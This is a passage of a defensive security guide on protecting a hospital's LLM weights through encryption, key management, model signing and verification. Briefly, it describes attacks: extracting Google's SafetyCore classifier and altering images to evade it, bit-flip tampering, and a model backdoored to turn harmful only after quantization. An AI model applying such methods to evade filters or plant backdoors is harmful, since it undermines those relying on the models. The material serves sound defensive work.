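Most disk encryption uses a method called AES-XTS. Brož and Sedláček (2025), in *XTS mode revisited*, name BitLocker, VeraCrypt, Cryptsetup and self-encrypting drives among its users. It encrypts each block of 16 bytes separately:

- C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the unencrypted block, C is the encrypted block, and E is encryption with the AES cipher and a secret key. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings of bits, giving 1 wherever they differ. T depends on a second key, the sector number, and the block's position in the sector, so identical blocks encrypt differently in different places on the disk.

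NIST (2010), the US standards agency, approved AES-XTS for keeping stored data confidential but warned that it does not authenticate the data. AES-XTS produces encrypted data exactly as long as the plain data, which leaves no room for the extra bytes that authentication needs. NIST explains that adding those bytes is not feasible on the storage devices AES-XTS was designed for.

Without those bytes, the disk can't detect an altered block. If an attacker without the key overwrites one encrypted block of a weight file, the block decrypts to 16 random bytes. These replace eight 16-bit weights, and the server loads them without an error. The attacker can't choose the new values, but one very large weight can ruin a model's answers, as the bit-flip experiments showed. An attacker who kept an old copy of a sector can also put it back in the same place, where it decrypts correctly.

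Brož and Sedláček attribute the gap to the usual assumption in disk encryption that an attacker steals the device and sees the encrypted data only once. They point out that real attackers may be able to return and modify that data. RAND lists hardware-based encryption of stored weights as a protection against both theft and tampering, which overstates the protection against tampering if the hardware is a self-encrypting drive.

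The next version of the standard won't change this. NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) announces a draft that limits how much data one key may encrypt. The limits address a coincidence between blocks, whose probability Brož and Sedláček put at about one in a trillion for 256 TiB of data.

Authenticated encryption adds a tag, usually 16 bytes, that the program computes from the encrypted data and the key. On decryption, the program recomputes the tag and refuses the file if the two tags differ. The tag also helps keep the weights secret. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) warns that without it, an attacker might recover weights by flipping bits in the encrypted model and watching how the model's answers change.

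The most common method, AES-GCM, has two limits that matter for weight files. It can encrypt at most 2³⁶ − 32 bytes (68.7 GB) at a time, according to a correction to an internet standard (Smith, 2017, *RFC Errata*). A 140 GB model must therefore be split into at least three pieces, which is no trouble if it already comes in files of a few gigabytes. Each encryption also needs a nonce, a number that the program must never use twice with the same key. Reusing one has serious consequences for both confidentiality and integrity, according to a draft from the IRTF, which researches internet protocols.

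The hospital should use a ready-made method such as AES-GCM rather than build its own combination of encryption and a separate check for tampering. NIST's *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2026) proposes to reconsider the agency's approval of such combinations for key wrapping (encrypting one key with another), because they may introduce unexpected weaknesses.

A valid tag shows only that somebody with the key produced the file. Each GPU server receives the key at start-up, so an intruder on one could encrypt an altered model and give it a valid tag. The hospital therefore also needs a signature made with a key that the GPU servers never hold.

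### CryptoTensors

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, added tensor encryption to the safetensors format. A safetensors file has a header, which lists each tensor's name, shape and position, and a body with the numbers. CryptoTensors encrypts the tensors in the body without moving them, so existing software can still read the header and find its way around the file. The header gains four fields:

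- **Keys:** where to find the master key and the key for checking the signature, which may be a local file, a web address or a key service.
- **Encryption:** for each tensor, its own data key in encrypted form, with the nonces and tags needed to decrypt it.
- **Policy:** the conditions for using the model, one set for the loading program to check and another for the key service.
- **Signature:** a signature over the rest of the header.

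Each tensor has its own random data key, and the master key encrypts all the data keys. This adds only about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 178 KB for a 32-billion-parameter model with 707 tensors.

Loading goes as follows:

1. The loader reads the header and looks for the field about keys. If the field is missing, the loader treats the file as ordinary safetensors.
2. It fetches the public signing key from the source named in the header and checks the signature.
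3. It checks the local conditions, such as which machine it is running on.
4. It sends the header and its measurements of the machine to the key service. The service checks the signature and its own conditions, then returns the master key.
5. When the serving program first asks for a tensor, the loader decrypts that tensor's key, then the tensor, and keeps the plain copy in memory.

The first two steps do not fully prevent tampering. An attacker with write access could replace the encrypted file with an altered, unencrypted one, and the loader would accept it as ordinary safetensors. The attacker could also write a new header that names their own signing key. The hospital would have to configure its loader to refuse unencrypted files and accept only preconfigured signing keys.

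Zhu and colleagues assume that the key service is trustworthy and do not cover how to protect it. That is a large assumption, because the service controls who can read the model. Their design also sends the master key to the server, so an intruder on the server could decrypt every other model encrypted under that key. It is safer for the service to keep the master key and return only the data keys.

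Users can choose to encrypt only some tensors. Encrypting 10% of them added about 5% to the time needed to save an 8-billion-parameter model. For the hospital, the time saved would not justify the risk. Fine-tuning may have changed every tensor, so the unencrypted ones could still contain patient text, and a thief could replace the encrypted ones with tensors from the public base model.

### The cost of decryption at start-up

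Zhu and colleagues measured their software with vLLM, the hospital's serving program.

| Model | Load time, ordinary file | Load time, encrypted file | Tokens per second, ordinary | Tokens per second, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.3 s | 2.1 s | 197 | 194 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 s | 27.1 s | 116 | 113 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.1 s | 61.9 s | 78 | 79 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 s | 111.9 s | 43 | 43 |

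Encryption slows model loading but hardly affects the speed of answers, because the model runs from decrypted weights. Zhu and colleagues report an average loading slowdown of about eight times, but their measurements across six models range from six to 20 times and average about 13.

Decryption takes up little of that time. Loading one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.055. Most of the rest was spent copying the data and converting it for Python, which better software could avoid.

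If load time grows in proportion to size, the hospital's 140 GB model would take about four minutes to load encrypted, compared with 16 seconds unencrypted. Decryption alone would account for about 25 seconds. The real difference would probably be smaller, because the unencrypted files in the test were probably already in main memory. They loaded far faster than the test machine's hard disk could deliver them. The hospital's servers read the model over a network, which takes almost two minutes at 10 gigabits per second even without encryption.

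A few extra minutes once a month is a minor delay for a server that then runs for weeks. The delay is more frequent on phones, which may have to reload the weights for each request. *FlexServe* (2026) reports that decrypting an 8-billion-parameter model on a phone during a request raised the computing time from 2.8 to 3.3 seconds.

### Data keys and wrapping keys

The hospital needs to give its servers the data key without storing it beside the files, where a thief could find it. The usual solution is to encrypt the data key with a second key, the wrapping key, which stays inside a hardware security module (HSM) or a key service.

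1. The release machine generates a random 32-byte data key for this version of the model.
2. It encrypts the files with authenticated encryption before they leave the machine.
3. It sends the data key to the HSM or key service, which encrypts ("wraps") it and returns the result.
4. It stores the wrapped key with the encrypted files and erases the plain data key.
5. When a GPU server starts, it proves its identity to the service and sends the wrapped key.
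6. The service checks that this server may run this model, unwraps the data key and returns it over an encrypted connection. It logs the server, the model and the time.
7. The server decrypts the weights into memory and erases the data key.

Step 7 can go wrong if the serving program expects ordinary files. An engineer may then have the server decrypt the weights to its local drive, which leaves an unencrypted copy there. Decrypting the weights to a folder held in main memory avoids this, but the server needs 140 GB of free memory, and swap must be off.

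NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) gives an example with three layers of keys. An organisation's top key protects a wrapping key for each application, which protects that application's data keys. NIST recommends keeping the top key offline, for instance in a safe that takes two people to open, unless the storage system itself protects it. Two layers are enough for a hospital with one model and one adapter.

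NIST also suggests using each data key for no more than a single file, so that one leaked key exposes less. This helps less with model weights than with office documents. A server needs all of a model's files at start-up and requests their keys together, so an intruder who can get one key can usually get them all.

The key service's log, which the storage administrator can't edit, also helps detect intruders. If the hospital uses one data key for the model and restarts each of its four servers once a month, the service should release that key four times a month. A fifth release means an unplanned restart or an intruder.

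Key theft can also get around the limit on outgoing data. A thief who already has an encrypted backup needs only the 32-byte key to open it, and that is too small for any daily limit to stop. The hospital shouldn't publish its encrypted model, although Zhu and colleagues write that owners can safely distribute encrypted models even through public websites. If it did, the model's secrecy would depend entirely on nobody ever leaking the key.

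### Changing a key

Changing the wrapping key is quick. The service unwraps the data key with the old wrapping key and wraps it again with the new one, and the large files stay as they are. With AES-GCM, a wrapped key takes up 60 bytes:

- 12 (nonce) + 32 (encrypted data key) + 16 (tag) = 60 bytes

Some services add a little more. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, returns a second nonce with each wrapped key.

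| | Model | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| New wrapping key | 60 bytes rewritten | 60 bytes rewritten |
| New data key | 140 GB rewritten | 0.4 GB rewritten |

A new wrapping key is enough for routine changes, such as a move to a new HSM. It is not enough if somebody may have obtained the data key, since the same data key still opens the files. The hospital needs a new data key in these cases:

- An intruder controlled a GPU server while it was starting.
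- The wrapping key leaked, and somebody may have copied the wrapped data key that is stored with the files.
- Cryptographers find a weakness in the encryption method.

Re-encryption doesn't take long. Zhu and colleagues saved an encrypted 32-billion-parameter model in 150 seconds, so the hospital's model would probably take five or six minutes. Replacing every copy in the registry, on shared storage and in the backups takes longer. Re-encryption doesn't protect a copy that a thief already has, because the old key still opens it.

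Every release gets a new data key, so the hospital rarely needs to re-encrypt a version in use. The hospital must keep an old wrapping key for as long as any backup depends on it.

### Where to keep the wrapping key

| Wrapping key held by | Servers can restart without staff | Works without an outside connection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM on the site | Yes | Yes | Cost, especially as the hospital needs two in case one fails |
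| Trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip in each server | Yes | Yes | A thief who takes the whole server has a machine that unlocks itself |
| Network key service | Yes, while they can reach it | Only if the service runs on the site | No server can restart while it is down |
| Operator with a passphrase or smart card | No | Yes | A server that restarts at night waits for somebody to arrive |

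An HSM protects the wrapping key even from its administrators, who can use the key but not copy it. But it can't distinguish legitimate requests from malicious ones, so an intruder on a GPU server can request the data key the same way the serving program does.

A TPM measures the software that a server starts with and releases its key only if the measurements match those on record. This stops a thief from starting the server with a different operating system to get the key. A routine firmware update can also change the measurements and lock the hospital out of its model until an administrator records the new ones. Each TPM has its own key, so the release process has to wrap the data key four times, once for each server.

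With a network key service, the hospital can see every key release and cut off a suspect server from one place. Each server needs a credential to log in to the service, and anyone who copies that credential can pose as the server. Keeping it in the server's TPM makes it much harder to copy.

Having an operator unlock the weights at the console works for a machine that restarts twice a year under supervision, but not for a clinical service that has to restart at three in the morning.

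Some sites have no outside connection. Vandenberghe and colleagues built a system for devices that must start offline. They burn a secret into the processor's write-once fuses, which only a protected area of the processor can read, and the device derives the model's key from that secret. Their prototype ran small image models without a GPU, so it couldn't run the hospital's model. On an ordinary server, an HSM or a TPM can also make the key available without an outside connection.

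The hospital's best choice is a key service on its own premises, with the wrapping key in an HSM, a second HSM in another building, and each server's credential in that server's TPM. After a power cut, the key service has to start before the GPU servers, so it must not depend on anything it unlocks. If the group can't afford HSMs, TPMs alone still protect the files from the storage administrator and from thieves who take drives or backups, but the group would lose the central log.

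### Backup, split custody and destruction

If the hospital loses the wrapping key, it can't decrypt its model or any backup of it. NIST advises keeping a wrapping key archived or offline for as long as anyone needs it to unwrap anything. A backup of the files should never include the unencrypted key, because anyone who stole the backup would then have both the files and the key.

Splitting the backup key prevents one person from using it alone. The simplest method gives two people half each, but then either of them can lose the key for everyone. Secret sharing avoids this by letting any two of three people rebuild it. Suppose the secret is 7. The hospital picks a random slope, say 3, draws the line y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point:

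- first engineer: x = 1, y = 10
- second engineer: x = 2, y = 13
- security manager: x = 3, y = 16

Any two points determine the line, and the line's height at x = 0 is the secret. The first two points, (1, 10) and (2, 13), give a slope of 13 − 10 = 3 and a secret of 10 − 3 = 7. One point isn't enough to find the secret, because a line can pass through that point and any height at x = 0. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

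The three people should keep their shares in different places, and the hospital should rebuild the key and restore the model from backup once a year. Without this yearly test, it may not discover until an emergency that someone has left and taken a share with them.

The hospital can destroy data quickly by erasing every copy of the wrapping key that protects it. All files that depend on that key become unreadable, including copies that the inventory missed. Deleting the wrapped data key wouldn't work, because each backup contains its own copy. The hospital should give each model version a separate wrapping key so that it can retire one version without losing the others.

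Deleting the wrapping key makes only encrypted copies unreadable, so the operator still has to destroy any failed drives that hold unencrypted weights. A thief who kept an unwrapped data key can also still decrypt any stolen copy that was encrypted with it.

### The weights must be decrypted to run

Critics of weight encryption object that it doesn't stop someone who controls the machine, because that person can wait for the program to decrypt the model and take it then.

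Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, make this argument after extracting a model from SafetyCore, a Google service that detects nudity in images on Android phones. They searched the service's files on a Pixel 6 and found the model by a four-letter marker near the start of the file. They converted it to a format suited to attacks and reversed its compression closely enough to calculate how small changes to an image would alter its classification. They could then change images to get past the filter.

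The case shows how easily somebody can take an unprotected model, but it is weak evidence about encryption because Google had not encrypted that file. Guyomard and colleagues also describe in general terms how an attacker would copy an encrypted model. An attacker with administrator rights on the device attaches a debugging tool to the function that loads models and copies the model as it passes through. That function is easy to find because most programs that run models are open source.

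Surveys of phone apps give a mixed picture of how well this works:

- *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which 41% of apps with machine-learning models didn't protect them at all. Researchers could still extract 66% of the protected ones.
- *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 leading apps by driving each app's own code. It also reports that techniques for taking models from memory often fail outside the laboratory.
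- *THEMIS* (2025) reports a small trial in which a known method of capture from memory failed on nearly half of the encrypted models.

The failures shouldn't reassure the hospital much, because those tools had to work on many different apps. An intruder on a GPU server has to deal with only one well-documented program and can adapt to it by hand. The hospital should assume that an administrator of a GPU server can take the model even if it is encrypted.

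Encryption reduces the number of people who can steal the model. Without it, storage administrators and backup operators could do so by copying files. With it, they would also need control of a GPU server or access to the key service, where they would have to get past other administrators and leave entries in another log. A phone's owner, however, already controls the machine that decrypts the model. A customer running a vendor's model on its own server does too, so the vendor should release the key only after attestation.

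Some researchers scramble the weights so that the complete model never sits in memory. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) removes the strongest patterns from each table of weights and moves them into an adapter, part of which stays in the device's secure hardware. The language models tested worked as before with that part but produced nonsense without it. The method added less than 1% to an image model's computing time.

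Ahn and colleagues claim that their method resists known attacks, but they don't claim cryptographic guarantees. When they retrained a scrambled image model on 100,000 examples, its score for matching images to descriptions rose from 0.118 to 0.231. The original model scored 0.267. The method would suit the hospital badly because a thief could probably take close substitutes for the missing patterns from the public base model.

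### Common failures

| Failure | How it happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The key is stored beside the file | An engineer puts it in a start-up script or a settings file so that restarts work | Copy the model folder and the scripts to a machine without access to the key service, and try to load the model |
| Plain weights remain after encryption | The release process writes a plain file first, and a snapshot or temporary folder keeps it | Search again for the hashes of the plain files, including in snapshots |
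| One key covers every model | The first set-up becomes the template for later ones | List the wrapping keys and the models that each one protects |
| Nobody can find the key | The only copy was in a failed HSM or with an employee who left | Restore a backup using only the offline key |

The failure the hospital is most likely to have already is unencrypted copies of the model. Its fourteen nightly backups were made before the weights were encrypted, and each contains the whole model in readable form. The group should make one encrypted backup, confirm that it can restore the model from that backup, and only then delete the fourteen old ones.

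If the key is lost, an engineer may be able to recover the decrypted weights from the memory of any GPU server that is still running. Nobody should restart the servers until the weights are saved.

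## Sign the weights and verify them before they load

An intruder on one of the hospital group's GPU servers can use the data key to encrypt an altered model, so the release process also has to sign each version. Only the release process has the private signing key, and the GPU servers need only the public key to check the signature.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software, maintains a common format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how one signature covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and other files together:

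1. The signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model folder.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, using a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the details needed to check them in a small file called the signature bundle. The bundle sits beside the model, whose own files don't change.
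5. Before using the model, a verifying tool checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

A signature kept in a separate file works with any model format. Storing signatures inside the models would require changes to an ever-growing number of formats, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI).

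The hospital lists the model, adapter and chat template in one signed manifest instead of signing each file separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) warns that with separate signatures, users could mix files from different releases. For example, somebody could pair the hospital's current model with last year's adapter, and every signature would still be valid.

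The toy model below has three files, each so short that anyone can recompute its hash. The table shows the first eight of the 64 characters in each SHA-256 hash.

| File | Contents when signed | Hash in the manifest | Contents at loading | Hash at loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 1 | 6b86b273 | 1 | 6b86b273 |
| config.json | true | b5bea41b | true | b5bea41b |
| chat_template.jinja | hello | 2cf24dba | Hello | 185f8db3 |

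If an attacker changes one byte of the template, such as a lowercase h to a capital H, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and verification fails for the whole model even though the weights are intact. If the attacker also updates the hash in the manifest to match, the signature no longer matches the manifest.

The check also fails if a file is missing. Red Hat signed a small IBM model, deleted its configuration file and got an error on the next check. The hospital's check should also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list, because an added file could contain code for the loader to run. The OMS tool skips files left by the version-control program Git, so its documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), shows users deleting the Git folder before they sign.

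### Why a checksum in the same folder proves little

Many download pages offer a plain checksum, which is a hash without a signature. If the checksum is in the model folder, anyone who can replace the weights can also calculate the new hash and overwrite the old one. The check still detects damage from a broken download or a failing disk, but it doesn't detect a deliberate change.

A checksum can detect tampering if whoever alters the model can't also alter the checksum. The hospital could, for example, copy the hashes into a protected settings file on each GPU server. For a single release, this works about as well as a signature, but an engineer has to update all four servers with each new one. With signing, the hospital can keep the manifest with the model, even in storage it doesn't fully trust, and the servers can use the same public key across releases.

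That public key needs the same care as a checksum. The signature bundle usually contains a copy of the key or certificate, and a verifier that relies on this copy will accept a model signed with an attacker's key. An administrator should install the correct key on each server in advance, outside the model folder.

### Certificates, bare keys and Sigstore

OMS works with several kinds of signing key. A bare key pair is a private key and a public key with no certificate. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person or system. An organisation can issue its own certificates through a certificate authority.

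The open-source project Sigstore removes the need to store a signing key. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. Sigstore's tool creates a new key, signs the model and deletes the key. It also records the signature and certificate in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Verifiers check that the certificate names the account they expect.

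| | Own certificates | Bare key pair | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each server needs | The authority's certificate | The public key | Sigstore's root certificates and the signer's expected account |
| Signing on an isolated network | Yes | Yes | Only with a private Sigstore service |
| Verifying on an isolated network | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the log's proof in the bundle and a local copy of the root certificates |
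| Changing the signing key | Issue a new certificate | Install a new public key on every server | Automatic, because every signature uses a new key |
| Main weakness | Somebody has to run the authority | No expiry date or owner's name | Anyone who takes over the account can sign |

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends short-lived certificates as the default for every model. Google agrees, arguing that the average developer doesn't want to manage keys and replace them after a theft. A company that monitors the public log can also discover whether someone has signed a model in its name.

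These benefits matter most to a publisher with many developers and unknown users. The hospital signs about once a month, on one release machine, for four servers of its own. The public log would also show outsiders which account signed and when. If the hospital already issues certificates for its staff and computers, it should sign with one of those. Otherwise, a key without a certificate is enough.

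### Who signs models

According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signed models carry a badge, and customers can verify the signatures with the OMS tool and NVIDIA's public certificate. Under NVIDIA's instructions, customers download that certificate from the same service as the model, so they should confirm it through another channel and keep a copy for later checks.

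One signed entry is a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1, close in size to the hospital's model. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that the files match the ones Meta released.

Other companies were further behind. HiddenLayer, an AI security company that helped develop OMS, described Google as still at the prototype stage in 2025. There seems to be no public count of signed models, but most are probably still unsigned. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models and that many repositories offer limited cryptographic evidence of where a model came from. By contrast, Linux distributions have signed their software packages for decades.

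The hospital may therefore find that its base model has no signature. It can still compare the files with hashes that the developer published somewhere else, then record its own manifest on the day of the download and sign it. This protects the model from then on but can't repair a bad download, because a stored hash shows only that the bytes haven't changed since somebody recorded the hash (Nesbitt, *Signing is for the bad days*, 2026).

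### When to verify

| Time of the check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival | Changes at the download site or on the way | All later changes |
| On admission to the cluster | Changes in storage before the container first starts | Changes before a later restart of the same container |
| At each load | Changes in storage up to the check | Changes between the check and the load |
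| On each disk read | Changes in storage at any time | Changes in memory |

OpenSSF wants users to check a model when it reaches a model hub, when someone selects it for an application, and when it is used as input for another model. For the hospital, the last check means the fine-tuning job should not start if the base model fails.

Many organisations run containers on a cluster, a group of servers managed by a program such as Kubernetes. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks a model's signature before the serving container starts and blocks the container if the check fails. Sigstore called the add-on alpha software at the time, but Red Hat now distributes a version of it.

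When Kubernetes creates a container, the add-on checks it only if it has a particular label. Anyone who can start a container without the label can skip the check, so the cluster needs a separate rule that requires the label. Files can also go unchecked after a crash, because Kubernetes usually restarts a crashed container without repeating the start-up checks, and the serving program then reads the files again.

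The serving software also needs a signature check, because an altered copy could bypass every other rule. Kyverno, a program that enforces rules on Kubernetes clusters, can block unsigned container images. Its documentation includes an example that uses a fixed public key and skips Sigstore's public log, which suits a site without an internet connection.

Checking the weights at each load gives the hospital the most protection for the least work. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) proposes faster ways to check models and argues for verifying them before every use, because insiders can alter files long after the first check. It cites an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

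Linux can also check data on every disk read. dm-verity protects a whole disk or disk image, and fs-verity protects single files. Both use a Merkle tree. Linux hashes each small block of data, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until one root hash remains. To check a block, it recalculates only the hashes between that block and the root.

- 140 GB ÷ 4,096 bytes = about 34 million blocks
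- 34 million × 32 bytes = about 1.1 GB of hashes

For the hospital's model, checking a block takes at most five hash calculations. An altered block causes a read error, so its contents never reach the serving program. The root hash has to come from a signed source, or an attacker could rebuild the whole tree.

fs-verity doesn't work through an NFS share, so it would suit the hospital only if each server had its own copy of the files. With dm-verity, the release process could publish the model as one read-only disk image on the shared storage, and each GPU server would check the blocks itself. The storage administrator could still damage the image and stop the service, but couldn't make a server load different weights.

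### How long hashing takes

Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing an 8.6 GB model on a processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At that speed:

- 8.6 ÷ 26 = 0.33 GB per second
- 140 ÷ 0.33 = 424 seconds, or about seven minutes

SHA-256 is faster on recent processors because they have special instructions for it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that verifying 10,000 models of 50 GB each takes 50 to 100 hours, which works out at 50 to 100 seconds for 140 GB. Elsewhere it gives a time of several minutes for a 100 GB model, so the hospital should time its own servers.

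A processor can't easily split the hashing of one file across cores, because each step of a standard hash needs the previous step's result, but it can hash separate files at the same time. With eight cores working on eight files, the slowest estimate falls from seven minutes to about 53 seconds. OMS also lets a signer divide very large files into pieces and list a hash for each piece.

Faster hashing doesn't help if the data arrive slowly. A server that hashes the files during the two-minute network transfer can finish soon after the last file arrives.

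GPUs can hash much faster than CPUs. Gan and Ghodsi used a Merkle tree to hash thousands of blocks at once, and an NVIDIA A100 was about 52 times as fast as the CPU. At that ratio, the seven-minute check would take about eight seconds. The signer has to use the same tree, because a Merkle root differs from an ordinary hash of the same file. In 2025, Red Hat said the OMS tool might support GPU hashing in future.

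### The gap between checking and loading

If a server checks the files on shared storage and then tells the serving program to load them from there, it reads each file twice. Anyone who can write to the storage could swap a file between the two reads. The check would pass, and the server would load the altered file.

The hospital can close this gap by checking the same copy that it loads:

1. The server decrypts the files into a private folder in main memory.
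2. The verifying tool checks that copy, using the public key already installed on the server.
3. The serving program loads the model from the same folder, which it can't write to.

For this to work, the release process has to sign the files before it encrypts them, so that the manifest contains the hashes of the decrypted files.

Spoczynski and Melara point out a smaller remaining gap. The processor checks the weights in main memory, but the model runs from GPU memory, so an attacker who controls the connection between the two could change the weights in transit. Their design and *Sentry* both avoid this by hashing the weights on the GPU. This is harder with a serving program such as vLLM, which splits and rearranges weights as it loads them, because the hash would match only if the signer had calculated it for the same arrangement.

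An attacker who can alter GPU memory during loading usually has administrator rights already and could turn off the check. Closing the gap in storage is much more important for the hospital.

### A new signature after every conversion

Quantizing the hospital's model or merging the adapter into the base model produces a file with different bytes, so the old signature isn't valid for it. The engineer has to sign the new file and record where it came from, or nobody can later show that, for example, the 4-bit version came from the approved model.

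*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record for this purpose. The record contains the hashes of the original and quantized models, the quantization method, the conversion tool and its hash, and the rounding error in each layer. The proposal was one company's draft and expired in October 2026, but its list of what to record is useful. The hospital can save such a record as an ordinary file in the model folder, where the new manifest will cover it.

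Sharif suggests rejecting a conversion if any layers have unusually large rounding errors, since somebody may have altered those layers. This check may miss some attacks. Sharif also cites research in which a model behaved normally at full precision and harmfully after quantization, with a success rate of 88.7%. Ordinary rounding can produce the harmful behaviour in such a model, so the errors may look normal. The hospital therefore needs to test the 4-bit version itself.

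When a model arrives without any record, Cisco's Model Provenance Kit estimates whether it shares an origin with another model. According to Help Net Security, the kit first compares the models' structure and, if that is inconclusive, compares patterns in the weights that usually survive fine-tuning. This could expose a publisher who falsely claims to have trained a model from scratch. It can't show that a model is safe, because a copy with a backdoor has the same origin as the genuine model.

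### Provenance first, then behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA advised companies to "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security. The order makes sense because a test result applies only to the exact file tested. If the hospital spends two weeks testing a model but can't show that its servers run the same file, it has learned little about the model its staff are using.

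But a valid signature doesn't show how the model behaves. In arguing for signing, Google explicitly assumes that nobody has compromised the training systems, and even an honest publisher can sign a model that gives poor medical advice. So the hospital also has to test the model, although its tests could miss a backdoor.

A signed release can still be malicious. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how attackers compromised the software project Ultralytics in December 2024. The first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process, so they had valid signed records of their origin. Attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those releases had no such records. Signing didn't stop the first batch, but it helped investigators tell the two batches apart.

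CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, since an insider could alter the model between training and release. The hospital also wants a signature to mean that the model passed its tests. It can have both by signing twice:

1. The training job signs the model as soon as training ends.
2. The testers check that signature, test the model and add their results to the folder.
3. The release process confirms that the weights haven't changed and signs the whole folder with a different key.

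The GPU servers accept only the release key, so they can't load a model that nobody has tested.

A model with a valid signature can still break the hospital's rules. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a cluster that refused a signed model because of its licence. CoSAI gives the example of a policy that bans pickle files, whoever signed them.

Checking a file's signature doesn't detect changes to the weights after they load into memory, so the hospital still needs the hourly questions with known answers to catch severe damage to a running model.

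### Old versions and stolen keys

A signature on an old version stays valid. Suppose version 6 of the hospital's model had a template that gave wrong doses for children, and version 7 corrected it. A storage administrator could replace the files in the version 7 folder with those from version 6, and every file would still match its signed manifest.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* advises organisations to pin versions and check for an authorised signer and a recent timestamp. Pinning means each server accepts only one named version, for instance by storing the hash of that version's manifest. A strict limit on a signature's age would not suit the hospital, because a model may run for a year and the servers would not restart once its signature was too old.

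The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, avoids this problem with a separate signed statement. The hospital's statement could be one line naming version 7 as current and giving an expiry date 30 days away. The release process would sign a new statement every week, leaving more than three weeks to repair a fault before the servers could no longer restart. An attacker could reuse an old statement only until it expired. If the hospital needed to return to version 6, the release process would sign a statement naming that version.

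Somebody who steals the release key can sign an altered model that every server will accept. The OMS tool can sign with a key held in an HSM, which prevents the key from being copied. An intruder on the release machine could still use the key to sign, so each signature should need a second person's approval. The HSM's log can also show misuse. For example, a hospital that releases one model a month should investigate a second signature in the same month.

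Revoking a key means getting verifiers to reject it. With a bare key, an administrator has to replace the public key on all four servers. With certificates, the authority adds the stolen key's certificate to a revocation list, but an isolated server will keep accepting the key until somebody delivers the list. The hospital should confirm that its verifying tool checks the list. Sharif recommends keeping a long-lived root key in an HSM and using it to approve signing keys that last for months, so that a stolen signing key doesn't force the hospital to replace the root.

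Sigstore's ten-minute certificates are meant to limit what a thief can do with a stolen login. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published by a software security company on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw that removed this limit. It involved Ed25519, a common signature method in which the verifier checks that:

- S·B = R + h·A

R and S are the two halves of the signature, B is a fixed point on a curve, A is the signer's public key, and h is a number calculated partly from the message. Sigstore accepted the curve's zero point as a public key. With that key, h·A is zero for any message, so the same signature is valid for every file. An attacker with a stolen login token could obtain a certificate and a timestamp for that signature once, then attach all three to new files indefinitely.

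Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported it. The OMS tool uses Sigstore's Python library, so anyone who verifies models signed through Sigstore should update that library. The flaw doesn't affect models that the hospital signs and checks with its own key.

After a key theft, the hospital can't rely on the date in a signature, because a thief can write any date. It should compare each version with a manifest that the thief couldn't have changed, such as a copy kept offline, and use a new key to sign the versions that match. It has to do the same for the versions in backups. Otherwise, the servers won't load them during an emergency restore, and an engineer may be tempted to turn off the check.

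## Run a vendor's model without giving the customer its weights

Suppose the hospital group also wants to license a proprietary model that drafts radiology reports. The vendor will send the model to the hospital only if nobody there can copy the weights. The controls described so far don't help the vendor, because the hospital's administrators set the file permissions, manage the keys and can read a server's memory. Hospital staff can also open the server's case.

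NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its design for such deployments compares three arrangements. An online service protects the vendor's weights but requires customers to send their data out. Customers can keep their data in-house if the vendor gives them the model files, but the vendor then loses control of the weights. Confidential computing aims to protect both the weights and the data by running the model on the customer's machine in memory that the machine's administrator can't read. The vendor releases the decryption key only after the hardware has proved what it is running.

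The hospital has reason to be wary too, because it would be running a sealed program, which it can't inspect, on a network that carries patient records. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out that whoever runs the machines can't be sure the vendor's software is harmless. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, treats protecting the data and protecting the model as separate aims, so a buyer should ask about each one.

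### What the processor and the GPU protect

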